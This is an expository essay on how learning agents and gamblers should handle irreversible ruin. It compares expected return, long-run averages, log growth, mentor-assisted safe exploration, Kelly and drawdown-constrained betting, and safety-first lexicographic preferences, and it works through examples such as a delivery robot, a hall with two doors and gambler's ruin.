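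Now suppose the hall pays a safe reward of s per step, where s is between 0 and 1. An agent that never leaves loses (1 − s) × T in either environment, because one door would have paid 1 per step. With s = 0.7, it loses 300 points over 1,000 steps, while an agent that tosses a coin loses 500 on average. Averaged over the two environments, a step behind a door earns 0.5 and a step in the hall earns s. So if s is at least one half, no policy can guarantee a smaller loss than (1 − s) × T. If s is lower, the coin toss has the smaller expected loss, but it leads to the bad door half the time. In both cases, the loss grows in proportion to T.

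Liaw and Plaut prove a similar result for an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to an action. If every situation is extremely unfamiliar, committing once could lose roughly as much reward as T good steps would gain, while always abstaining could forgo that entire gain. They also give an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T when situations come from a fixed distribution. It requires prior knowledge that committing is better than abstaining in one familiar kind of situation, and that rewards change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

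### The same doors under other objectives

The time average of the reward is 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other. It ranks the doors correctly, but an agent can use that ranking only if it already knows which door is which.

Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, present algorithms that learn policies with the best long-run average reward in multichain environments. These environments can contain traps, in which case the best achievable average depends on the starting state. The algorithms need to know in advance which states each action can lead to, and they may need data from several trajectories. In the hall, an agent with this advance knowledge would know that both doors are irreversible but not which one is better. To find out, it would need a second agent to open the other door, because an agent with a single history can open only one.

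Taking logarithms doesn't help either. Suppose the rewards of 1 and 0 are growth rates, so the logarithm of wealth rises by 1 per step behind the good door and stays constant behind the bad one. An agent that maximizes growth then faces the same problem, and in one of the two environments it loses at least half of the achievable growth on average.

A logarithm can make an agent more cautious about a danger it already suspects. Suppose the bad door pays 0.01 per step instead of 0, and the agent thinks each door is equally likely to be the good one. An agent that maximizes its expected long-run reward stays in the hall if s is above 0.505. An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of that reward stays if s is above 0.1, the square root of 1 × 0.01. This caution also keeps it away from the good door. One truthful answer about which door is good removes almost the entire loss under any of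 these objectives.

### Agents that try everything

Since no agent can guarantee low regret here, a researcher might ask only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it ends up. This weaker property is called *asymptotic optimality*. An agent behind the bad door has it, because no policy could earn more from there.

But even this weaker goal is dangerous, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They require the agent to reach the goal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and assume that the true environment never lets the agent earn nearly maximal rewards forever. With probability one, the agent is then either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it permanently loses any real opportunity to bring about its own destruction.

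The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it stops trying some sequence of actions after ten attempts. In another possible environment, which looks identical so far, the eleventh attempt would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent is not optimal there if it never makes that attempt, so it must try again. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero.

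One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to find out. A slightly weaker version of the theorem applies to the Thompson sampling agent that Leike and colleagues had proved asymptotically optimal.

### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make survival itself the objective. At each step, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor what to do. Its payoff μ is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm. The probability of getting through all T steps is

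μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Maximizing this product is the same as maximizing its logarithm, ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_T. The sum of logarithms therefore measures survival, without any assumption about tastes or compounding wealth. The steps do not have to be independent, because each payoff is conditional on survival so far.

A sum of payoffs can rank policies differently from a sum of their logarithms. Payoffs of 1 and 0.5 have a higher sum than two payoffs of 0.74, but they multiply to a 50% chance of survival instead of 55%. The difference almost disappears when every risk is small. For a risk of 1%, ln 0.99 is −0.01005, so the sum of logarithms is close to minus the sum of the risks.

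The agent in this model learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes its payoffs. The model assumes this because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. So given the same inputs and answers, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm makes the same choices whatever the payoffs are, and its guarantee for the sum of the payoffs is similar to its guarantee for their product.

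### Average risk and total risk

Most learning guarantees concern the average loss per step. Plaut and colleagues require the total risk of catastrophe to go to zero, which is much stronger. An agent that takes a 1% risk of catastrophe on each of 10,000 steps has a low average risk, but its chance of surviving all of them is 0.99^10,000, or about 10^−44.

The average risk per step can even tend to zero while death becomes certain. The table compares two agents whose risk per step shrinks as the planned number of steps, T, increases. The first takes a risk of 1/√T on each step, and the second 1/(T√T).

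| Steps | First agent's risk per step | First agent's chance of survival | Second agent's risk per step | Second agent's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.003% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10^−44 | 1 in a million | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Under 10^−434 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

This distinction matters for growth objectives because a growth rate is an average. The *geometric mean* of the payoffs is the T-th root of their product, and its logarithm is the average of ln μ over the T steps. For the first agent, the geometric mean rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then 0.999, approaching the perfect value of 1 even as the chance of survival approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues contrast their goal with earlier bandit results by Barman and colleagues, which bound the geometric mean and so control only the average chance of catastrophe.

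A single large risk can also barely affect the geometric mean. An agent that takes a 99% risk on its first step and none on the next 9,999 has a geometric mean of 0.9995 but only a 1% chance of survival. Over an infinite run, the first step has no effect on the geometric mean.

For a fixed number of steps, maximizing the geometric mean exactly also maximizes the chance of survival, because the two rank policies in the same order. But a learner usually only gets close to the maximum geometric mean, and a bound on the remaining gap does not ensure its survival.

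### When a mentor can help

Plaut and colleagues measure regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. They want regret to go to zero while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. Their first theorem shows this is impossible in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the worst-case regret tends to 1, so the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would.

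The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. A coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. The mentor's answer about one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked.

Suppose a million steps are divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent can ask 1,000 questions. A wrong action carries a risk of one in 20,000 in the middle of a section, and one in 40,000 on average. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000.

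The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a simpler pattern. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor questions at random times and reduces the weight of policies that give the wrong answer.
- Before it acts on one of these policies, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action for a similar input. If not, it asks.

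The first part limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits how dangerous each one can be. When the input is a single number, a million steps lead to roughly 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most about one in 10,000, for a total risk of about 1%. (These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.) The agent may have to ask about 100,000 questions, or 10% of the steps, but this share falls as the number of steps grows.

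The most important of the guarantee's several assumptions is *local generalization*: an action the mentor would take for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. Using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x, instead of the right action for x, changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The agent must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is not too complex. The class of rules of the form "brake if the distance is below some threshold" is simple enough, provided the inputs are not too concentrated in one place. The coin tosses in the impossibility proof, by contrast, produce patterns of unlimited complexity.

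The mentor must be safe too, since the agent learns to survive only about as well as the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no safe mentor exists for it.

### Earning rewards where mistakes are permanent

An agent usually has to do more than survive. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the method to Markov decision processes with rewards, irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. If the agent takes the bad door when the mentor would have taken the good one, the difference therefore includes all the rewards the agent misses afterwards.

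This regret is the sum of the reward lost by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent visits and the reward lost by ending up in worse states. Leaving the mentor's path can lose the agent at most T in reward, since each step gives at most 1. The total risk of a harmful departure shrinks as T grows, so multiplying it by T gives a regret that grows more slowly than T. Local generalization now has to hold for the probabilities of the next state as well.

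The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. But if n numbers describe each state, the bounds on both regret and questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, each bound comes to 3% of the steps for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. A robot with a camera would need far more than ten numbers, so the guarantee would mean little in practice.

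Kosoy had earlier obtained a guarantee for a finite number of states and possible environments. The agent picks an environment that fits its observations and plans the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action in every environment the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, it lets the advisor decide. The guarantee assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent can then outperform an advisor who often chooses poorly. If the agent's planning horizon grows from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the bound on the number of decisions it delegates rises only tenfold, and the bound on its average regret falls to a tenth.

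Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, also leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it does not need a finite number of states, but it relies on an idealized calculation over all computable environments.

The 2025 method avoids such calculations about possible environments, but it has to measure exactly how far each new state is from the states it has already asked about. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they describe as a major open problem.

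## Does ordinary expected return already count ruin?

Changing the objective does not help an agent find a trap it doesn't know about, but it might help one that knows the odds. Baumann and colleagues use their delivery robot example to suggest that it does. The direct route seems better on average, yet it almost surely destroys a robot that keeps using it. Expected return may overlook this ruin, depending on how many trips the designer counts.

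### The robot's expected total

A delivery by the direct route is worth 90 points, and a robot that someone destroys on the way earns nothing then or later. The robot therefore collects its 90 points on trip n only if it has survived n passages through the crowd, which has probability 0.99^n. Adding up the first N trips gives an expected total of

8,910 × (1 − 0.99^N),

compared with 80 × N for the detour.

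| Trips | Always direct | Always detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1 | 80 |
| 10 | 852 | 800 |
| 22 | 1,767 | 1,760 |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 8,851 | 40,000 |

The detour has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. The direct route's expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, which the detour earns in 112 trips.

A robot that can change routes does better still. On any one trip, the direct route earns 9.1 points more on average than the detour but carries a 1% chance of losing all later earnings, so it is worth taking only if the later trips are worth less than 910 points. Ten later trips are worth 852 points and eleven are worth 932. A robot that maximizes expected return therefore takes the detour until it has 11 trips left and then takes the direct route through the crowd, which is sensible if its owners will scrap it after the last trip.

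The detour also takes twice as long. If the designer counts time steps instead of trips, the direct route starts out earning 8.9 points per step while the detour earns 4, and the detour needs about 1,900 steps to catch up. By then, a robot on the direct route has a 15% chance of being intact.

Expected return leaves out all the lost deliveries only when the horizon is a single trip. With a longer horizon, it includes the loss of every delivery the robot would have made before the horizon.

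### Discounting and long-run averages

Discounting shortens the horizon gradually. If each trip counts γ times as much as the one before, the direct route is worth 89.1/(1 − 0.99γ) and the detour 80/(1 − γ). The detour is worth more when γ is above 0.919.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a threshold, even if it contains traps. At discount factors above it, any policy that maximizes discounted return also maximizes the long-run average reward. The threshold depends on the environment, and rarer dangers require more patience. If the crowd destroyed one robot in 1,000 trips instead of one in 100, the threshold would rise to 0.992.

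The long-run average reward is 0 per trip for the direct route and 80 for the detour. The equations that Yu and Heidt use for environments with irrevocable decisions first rule out any action that lowers the best achievable long-run average, then compare immediate rewards among the remaining actions. An intact robot can achieve an average of 80 and a destroyed one 0. Taking the detour preserves the 80, but a single direct trip lowers the expected value of that average to 0.99 × 80 = 79.2, so the first step rules it out.

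This criterion may even be too cautious. An agent following it would still take the detour if the direct route earned a million points per delivery, although the detour would then need more than 1.2 million trips for its average total to catch up.

### Both averages go to zero

Baumann and colleagues' own theorem applies to the robot. It concerns a fixed policy in an environment with finitely many states and bounded rewards that depend only on the current move. A *recurrent class* is a set of states that the process never leaves once it enters, and within which it keeps returning to every state. If there is only one such class, and the process does not run through it in a fixed cycle, the rewards are asymptotically ergodic, so the expected reward approaches the time average.

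A robot that always takes the direct route has two states, intact and destroyed. It is eventually destroyed and stays that way, so the destroyed state is the only recurrent class and the theorem applies. The expected reward on trip n is 90 × 0.99^n, which tends to zero. The average reward per trip along any one history also tends to zero, because trips after the robot's destruction add nothing.

Yet the tutorial lists the destroyed robot as an example of broken ergodicity, on the grounds that an absorbing state makes it impossible to reach every state from every other. The theorem does not require this. The robot's rewards do fail the stricter definition of ergodicity, because the expected reward on the first trip is 89.1 and the time average is zero, but the expected reward falls toward zero as the trips continue. Choosing the direct route is a mistake because it judges the route by one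 trip, and Baumann and colleagues describe the example as a warning about short-term averages.

### Compounding

In the coin game, the two averages differ however many rounds are played. The game has no absorbing state, and a longer horizon doesn't remove the difference, because staking everything maximizes expected wealth over any number of rounds. Here the growth criterion does change the choice, from staking everything to staking 25%.

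Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, give a similar example from biology. A plant population grows by 30% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in an equally likely bad year. After a century, the expected population is about 12 times its original size, but a century with 50 good and 50 bad years leaves 28% of the original population.

Compounding can make the averages differ even when the process is certain to stop. In another of their examples, a quantity triples each round and then has a 50% chance of stopping for good. Every history ends with a finite amount, but the expected final amount is infinite, because the amount triples with each round while the chance of reaching that round only halves.

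The same thing could happen to the delivery robot. Suppose it reinvested its earnings so that each delivery on the direct route paid 2% more than the last. Its expected reward would grow by a factor of 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 per trip. The expected reward on trip 500 would be about 11,600 points, all of it from the 0.7% of robots still intact. The expected total would favour the direct route over any horizon, even though every robot that kept using it would eventually be lost. Ordinary expected return therefore guards against ruin in the original example only because the rewards do not compound.

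A ceiling on wealth has a similar protective effect. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* works out how to maximize expected wealth in a game where a player starts with $25, has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet and can win at most $250. A player who reaches zero is out. With three or fewer bets left, the player should stake the whole $25. With 150 bets left, the best first stake is about $3, less than the $5 Kelly stake. Without the ceiling, the player should stake everything however many bets are left.

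Baier and colleagues also show that maximizing expected log wealth instead of expected wealth can change the choice even when compounding is sure to end. In their example, one action multiplies wealth by 4 and ends the game. The other doubles wealth and then, after each doubling, gives a 40% chance of another. Repeated doubling has the higher expected multiple, 6 against 4, but the lower expected logarithm, because 60% of the time it doubles wealth only once. The long-run growth rate can't be used to rank these actions, because wealth eventually stops changing under both and the rate is zero.

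### Certain absorption without compounding

The original robot's points are additive. Ergodicity economics prescribes no transformation for additive rewards, so its rule is to maximize their time average. This rule selects the detour, but average-reward reinforcement learning already does too, so the growth criterion adds nothing in this case.

If both routes led through a crowd, both would have a long-run average of zero, even if one were much more dangerous than the other. Neither criterion could then rank them, but an expected total could.

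### Several possible final fates

In a gambler's ruin problem with favourable odds, the time average is random, because only some histories end at zero. The table compares three fixed stakes for the gambler from earlier, who has $100, a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet and no target.

| Stake | Chance of ruin | Average gain per bet if never ruined | Expected long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
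| $10 | 1.7% | $2 | $1.97 |
| $20 | 13% | $4 | $3.47 |
| $100 | 67% | $20 | $6.67 |

The expected average counts ruin correctly and is still highest for the $100 stake. Many people would prefer a smaller stake, but "maximize the time average" does not determine which one, because each stake has two time averages. Maximizing expected log wealth rules out every stake that could end in ruin, so the gambler would not play at all.

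*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) examines whether a policy's expected score depends on how many histories the designer uses to evaluate it. The number of histories never matters for ordinary rewards, even when there are several possible permanent outcomes, but it can matter when the objective is not a simple sum or average of rewards.

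Suppose a designer wants a robot to divide its time evenly between two rooms, but the robot cannot leave the first room it enters. If a thousand such robots each choose a room by tossing a coin, together they divide their time almost evenly, but each robot spends all its time in one room. Santos and colleagues find that a single agent's long-run average matches the long-run average across many agents if random disturbances can always move the agent from any state to any other.

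If an agent could meet any of several final fates, it needs a judgment about how bad each one is. Its designer can express this judgment as a utility function, but cannot derive it from the dynamics.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make the general claim that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin on the scale of a society or the biosphere, though they leave individuals free to choose their own risks. They add up harm over all the time it lasts. They reason that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and no finite gain can outweigh even a small chance of it.

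An undiscounted expected return also adds up losses over all future time, and it gives the same answer for the robot's repeated choice. The argument is weaker for a single risk with permanent benefits. Suppose an upgrade has a 1% chance of destroying the robot and otherwise raises its earnings on the safe detour from 80 to 90 points per trip forever. The possible gain is then infinite, as is the possible loss, and the expected long-run average is higher with the upgrade (89.1 points per trip) than without it (80).

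Taleb and colleagues reply, with good reason, that people seldom take just one such risk. Someone who finds one reasonable will find the next one reasonable too, and even a tiny risk of ruin, repeated endlessly, makes ruin certain.

Baumann and colleagues mention another case with separate fates, in which the robot may start work in either a small town or a big city. They warn that averaging over the two could produce a policy that is wrong for both. But if the robot can tell where it is, maximizing expected return already gives it the best policy for each place. If it can't, the problem is that it lacks this information.

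### Short horizons and missing traps

Defenders of the growth view can accept the robot's arithmetic but reply that many real systems do not follow it. MorgneticField, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, concedes that standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected value over a whole history, but worries that people will build agents, including ones based on language models, that maximize expected value one step at a time and go bust.

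MorgneticField cites Haghani and Dewey's experiment with the $250 betting game, in which 28% of the 61 players lost everything even though the odds favored them. This shows that people overbet, but not that those players were trying to maximize expected value.

Horizons are often short in practice. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) found that long horizons are a basic obstacle when agents learn difficult tasks from recorded data, and that reducing the horizon helps considerably. Some ways of reducing it keep later rewards in the objective, but heavy discounting does not. If the delivery robot receives its points at the end of each trip and its designer discounts every time step, the detour has the higher discounted expected return only when the discount factor is above 0.9992. At 0.99, a common setting, the direct route's return is more than twice the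 detour's.

Time limits in training can have the same effect. Suppose each training episode stops after ten trips and the algorithm treats this as the end of the robot's life. A robot that is still intact at that point appears to have no more to earn than a destroyed one, so the algorithm prefers the direct route. For policies that must continue beyond the limit, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends adding the estimated value of continuing when an episode stops only because time is up, but not when the environment ends it.

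Other designers leave traps out. According to *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), current benchmarks do not vary how reversible an environment is, and some earlier work on learning without resets considered only reversible environments. The new benchmark lets researchers make irreversible states more severe and extensive in eight manipulation tasks. As they do, the performance of agents that learn without resets collapses because they get permanently stuck.

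These are good reasons to distrust a reported expected return, but a growth objective doesn't account for a trap missing from the model either. It also doesn't reliably correct for a short horizon. Suppose the robot has already collected 1,000 points, keeps them if someone destroys it, and maximizes the expected logarithm of its points after one more trip. It still takes the direct route, because over a single trip it loses only one delivery if it is destroyed.

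## What to maximize when some risk of ruin cannot be avoided

The delivery robot can take the detour and a gambler can keep part of the bankroll out of each bet, but other agents have no safe option. An insurer cannot stop its customers from making claims, and a retired couple must keep paying for food and rent when their savings run low. Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, observes that economic models often avoid such cases by letting people borrow or by assuming that they can always hold a safe asset. Kelly betting similarly assumes that the bettor can hold cash. Without a safe option, every choice carries some chance of leaving the agent with zero wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the expected logarithm of wealth is minus infinity for every choice, and the growth criterion cannot rank them.

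### Two policies with the same score

Suppose an agent must choose between two policies. The growth policy raises the logarithm of wealth by 0.02 a round, which means wealth grows by about 2%, but it has a 0.1% risk of ruin in every round. The cautious policy has a 0.05% risk of ruin in every round and produces no growth.

| | Growth policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 1,000 rounds | 37% | 61% |
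| Average number of rounds until ruin | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wealth after 1,000 rounds, if not ruined | 485 million times the start | Same as the start |
| Expected change in log wealth per round | Minus infinity | Minus infinity |

The growth criterion can't rank the two policies, though most people would think one is better, just as it can't rank the guns in Russian roulette by safety. An infinite horizon doesn't help rank them either, because ruin is then certain under both.

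### Refusing ruin at any price

Refusing every risk of ruin violates the continuity condition of expected utility theory. Stefánsson states this condition in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, there must be some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

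Suppose a person with logarithmic utility has a total wealth of $100 and can gamble to raise it to $110, at some risk of losing most or all of it. If losing would leave them with $1, they will accept a risk of up to 2.0%. If it would leave them with one cent, the limit is 1.0%, and even at 10^−100 dollars it is 0.04%. But if losing would leave them with nothing, the gamble's expected utility is minus infinity, so they will refuse it however small the risk.

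The usual argument that this is irrational starts from everyday behaviour. Many people say they would never risk their life for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny risk of death. Someone who refused every such risk could hardly leave the house, and staying at home carries some risk too.

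Stefánsson answers that refusing such risks is not irrational just because people take them, and that people who cross the street may not have thought of the danger at all. He also describes a case where refusal looks more reasonable, in which a society already enjoys a fantastic outcome and a gamble offers one person an extra minute of happy life at some risk of human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, to maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, rejects this gamble however small the risk. Stefánsson thinks refusing such a gamble is too extreme when the possible improvement is arbitrarily large.

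It is also hard to confine the refusal to catastrophes. Stefánsson imagines a ladder of outcomes separated by small steps, such as small differences in lifetime income. A person who wants more income would presumably risk falling one step for a good enough chance of rising one step. They should also accept a slightly worse bad outcome if its probability falls enough. Repeating this second trade moves the bad outcome down the ladder until the person is risking a catastrophe to rise one step. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must refuse the trade at some step.

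An agent with logarithmic utility refuses any bet that could leave it with nothing, but may accept one that could leave it with a single cent. This distinction makes sense for a bettor who can turn one cent back into a fortune, but much less sense for a company that will close in either case.

Treating the two policies as tied is unreasonable, even if no gain justifies added risk of ruin. The tie violates a second condition, independence, in the form used in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025). A person who prefers $110 to $100 should also prefer a 99% chance of $110 to a 99% chance of $100 if the remaining 1% means ruin in both cases. The logarithm gives both gambles a score of minus infinity, so it ranks them equally. An agent can put avoiding ruin above everything else and still care about the other outcomes when it can't rule ruin out.

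### Giving ruin a finite price

The simplest repair is to count ruin as a loss of L units of log wealth, where L is a finite number. The expected score per round is then

0.999 × 0.02 − 0.001 × L for the growth policy, and −0.0005 × L for the cautious policy.

The growth policy is better when L is below about 40. A loss of 40 log units leaves about four parts in a billion billion of the original wealth. Falling from $1 million to one cent is a loss of only 18.4 log units, so a person who regards ruin as no worse than that should choose the growth policy, despite its 63% chance of ruin within 1,000 rounds.

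The threshold also depends on how the designer adds up the scores. If the total covers 1,000 rounds, including any growth before ruin, the threshold rises to about 53, because an agent incurs the loss from ruin only once.

Assigning ruin a finite penalty L restores continuity and makes every pair of policies comparable. But choosing L means choosing a utility function, which ergodicity economics was meant to avoid. Zarov and colleagues made such a choice when they gave ruined attempts a finite score while training their trading model.

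### Survival first, growth second

As L rises, small differences in the risk of ruin outweigh larger and larger differences in growth. In the limit, the agent picks the policy with the best chance of survival and uses growth only to break ties. This ranking is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

Melvin Hausner's work supports this ranking. He proved in 1954 that preferences which meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions except continuity can still be expressed as expected utilities, but each outcome may need a list of numbers instead of one. Shakerinava and colleagues apply his theorem to Markov decision processes. They add a "Safety First" condition, under which any chance of an unsafe outcome is worse than any safe alternative, and show that two numbers are then enough.

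In one example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent has four steps, and leaving certain states carries a 10% risk of disaster. From one starting state, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the larger reward. The agent must track both its probability of safety and its expected reward, but they find that the best policies still have many of the convenient properties of ordinary ones.

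For the two policies in the table, this rule selects the cautious one over any fixed number of rounds. It would still do so if the other policy had a 0.051% risk of ruin per round and doubled wealth every round. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent would then improve its chance of survival by only 0.6 percentage points and give up the chance to multiply its wealth by 2^1000. Exact ties are rare when an agent estimates probabilities from data, so growth would almost never affect its choices.

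The designer must also choose a time horizon. Over an infinite horizon, both policies have a survival probability of zero, so the agent breaks the tie by comparing growth and picks the more dangerous policy. Dutta avoids this by maximizing the expected discounted time until bankruptcy, which gives later bankruptcy a better score even when bankruptcy is certain.

The rule also runs into difficulty when harm comes in degrees. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic. It regards x patients in intensive care as a catastrophe, and its experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most x − 1. The government is about to forgo a lockdown for the sake of the economy when an unreliable expert predicts x. Because this expert might be right, no economic benefit can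 now justify forgoing it, even though the predictions differ by only one patient. Stefánsson argues that making the threshold vague does not solve the problem, because the rule can then lead to circular choices or forbid every option.

The philosophers Bartha, DesRoches and Steel defend the rule partly on practical grounds. They argue that when nobody can estimate the probabilities and utilities well enough for an ordinary calculation, putting catastrophe first may lead to better decisions than false precision would. Stefánsson accepts that the rule may often be useful. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that binary harms such as extinction may be different, because almost going extinct is not a mild form of extinction. An absorbing state is binary in this sense, so his lockdown example is a weaker objection to the rule for an agent that can be destroyed than for an investor who wants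 to avoid "large" losses.

### Leaving ruin out of the average

A designer could instead rank policies by their growth in the histories where the agent avoids ruin, but this ranking would ignore how likely ruin is. The growth policy would score 0.02 and the cautious policy zero. A policy with a growth rate of 0.03 and a 50% risk of ruin per round would beat both, even though its chance of surviving ten rounds is about 0.1%.

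Ignoring only very small risks is less drastic. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* discusses theories that ignore risks below some threshold, usually a probability, though his own theory uses a different basis. A probability threshold works badly for repeated decisions. If an agent ignores every risk of up to 0.1% per round, it treats both policies as safe and chooses the growth policy, which will probably ruin it within 1,000 rounds. Applying the threshold to the whole period would prevent this, but then neither policy's risk is small enough to ignore.

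### Limiting how far wealth may fall

The risk-constrained Kelly rule limits *drawdown*, the fall in wealth below its starting level. In *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, Enzo Busseti, Ernest Ryu and Stephen Boyd derive a condition that enforces this limit. Let X be the factor by which one round multiplies wealth. To keep the chance of ever falling below a fraction α of starting wealth under β, the bettor calculates λ = log β/log α and chooses the bets with the highest expected log X that also satisfy

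E[X^(−λ)] ≤ 1.

The condition works because it stops the expected value of W^(−λ) from rising, where W is current wealth as a multiple of starting wealth. If W falls below α, W^(−λ) exceeds α^(−λ), which equals 1/β. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and never rises on average has a probability of at most β of ever reaching 1/β.

If the chance of ever losing more than 30% is limited to 10%, λ is 6.46. In the even-money bet with p = 0.6, the largest stake that meets the condition is about 5.4% of wealth, compared with a Kelly stake of 20%. Betting the smaller stake reduces growth from 2.0% to 0.9% per bet. The same condition also keeps the chance of ever losing half below about 1.1%.

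Busseti, Ryu and Boyd tested the rule on a larger problem with 19 risky bets, cash and 100 possible outcomes. They simulated each strategy 10,000 times over 100 rounds.

| Strategy | Growth rate per round | Chance of losing more than 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 0.062 | 40% |
| Risk-constrained, λ = 6.46 | 0.043 | 7% |
| Risk-constrained, λ = 5.5 | 0.047 | 10% |
| Fractional Kelly | 0.035 | 10% |

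At the same 10% risk, wealth grows about a third faster with the constrained bets than with fractional Kelly, because the constrained method also changes the mix of bets. In another example, with a continuous range of returns, the two methods perform about equally well.

Limiting drawdowns can reduce growth much more when a bet has a rare, severe loss. *On Kelly Betting* considers an investment that gains 15% with probability 0.95 and loses 95% otherwise. The Kelly stake is two-thirds of wealth, and the expected maximum drawdown is about 90%. Limiting this expected drawdown to 20% cuts the stake to about a tenth of wealth, which lowers the growth rate from 0.040 to 0.009 per round.

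A drawdown cap therefore helps a bettor who could avoid ruin anyway, but it doesn't help with the original two policies. If X can be zero, X^(−λ) is infinite with positive probability, and no value of λ satisfies the condition. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd explicitly assume that ruin does not occur.

A designer could still cap the probability of ruin over a fixed period. Over 1,000 rounds, neither policy meets a cap of 30%, and only the cautious policy meets a cap of 50%. Both meet a cap of 70%, and the designer would then choose the growth policy. The cap, like L, has to come from a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

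### The safest stake is rarely the fastest-growing one

These repairs matter partly because avoiding ruin and maximizing growth don't usually lead to the same choice. For example, suppose a gambler has 10 units, wants 20 and must bet at least one unit at a time at even money. The table gives the chance of reaching 20 before going broke.

| Chance of winning each bet | Betting one unit at a time | Betting everything at once |
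|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 98.3% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1.7% | 40% |

In the favourable game, the smallest stake is the safest, because small bets give the gambler's advantage time to outweigh bad luck. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) credits this result to Sheldon Ross. The Kelly stake at the start is 2 units, twice the safest stake. If the casino removed its minimum, the gambler could make ruin as unlikely as desired by lowering the stake, but growth would also fall towards zero.

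In the unfavourable game, smaller bets mean that the gambler must make more of them at odds that favour the casino. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that *bold play* maximizes the chance of reaching a target. The gambler stakes everything when holding less than half the target, and otherwise stakes just enough to reach it with one win. A Kelly bettor would stake nothing, which avoids ruin but doesn't help someone who must pay a debt of 20 units tomorrow.

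Bold play may not be best when the casino limits the stakes. Suppose a gambler has $49, needs $100 and may bet at most $30. Bold play stakes $30, which leaves $19 after a loss, and three wins in a row then lead only to $38, $68 and $98. A first stake of $29 leaves $20 after a loss, and three wins then lead to $40, $70 and $100. When the chance of winning each bet is small enough, the $29 stake is better. Schweinsberg proves that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target and the chance of winning is below one half, there is some fortune at which the gambler can improve on bold play.

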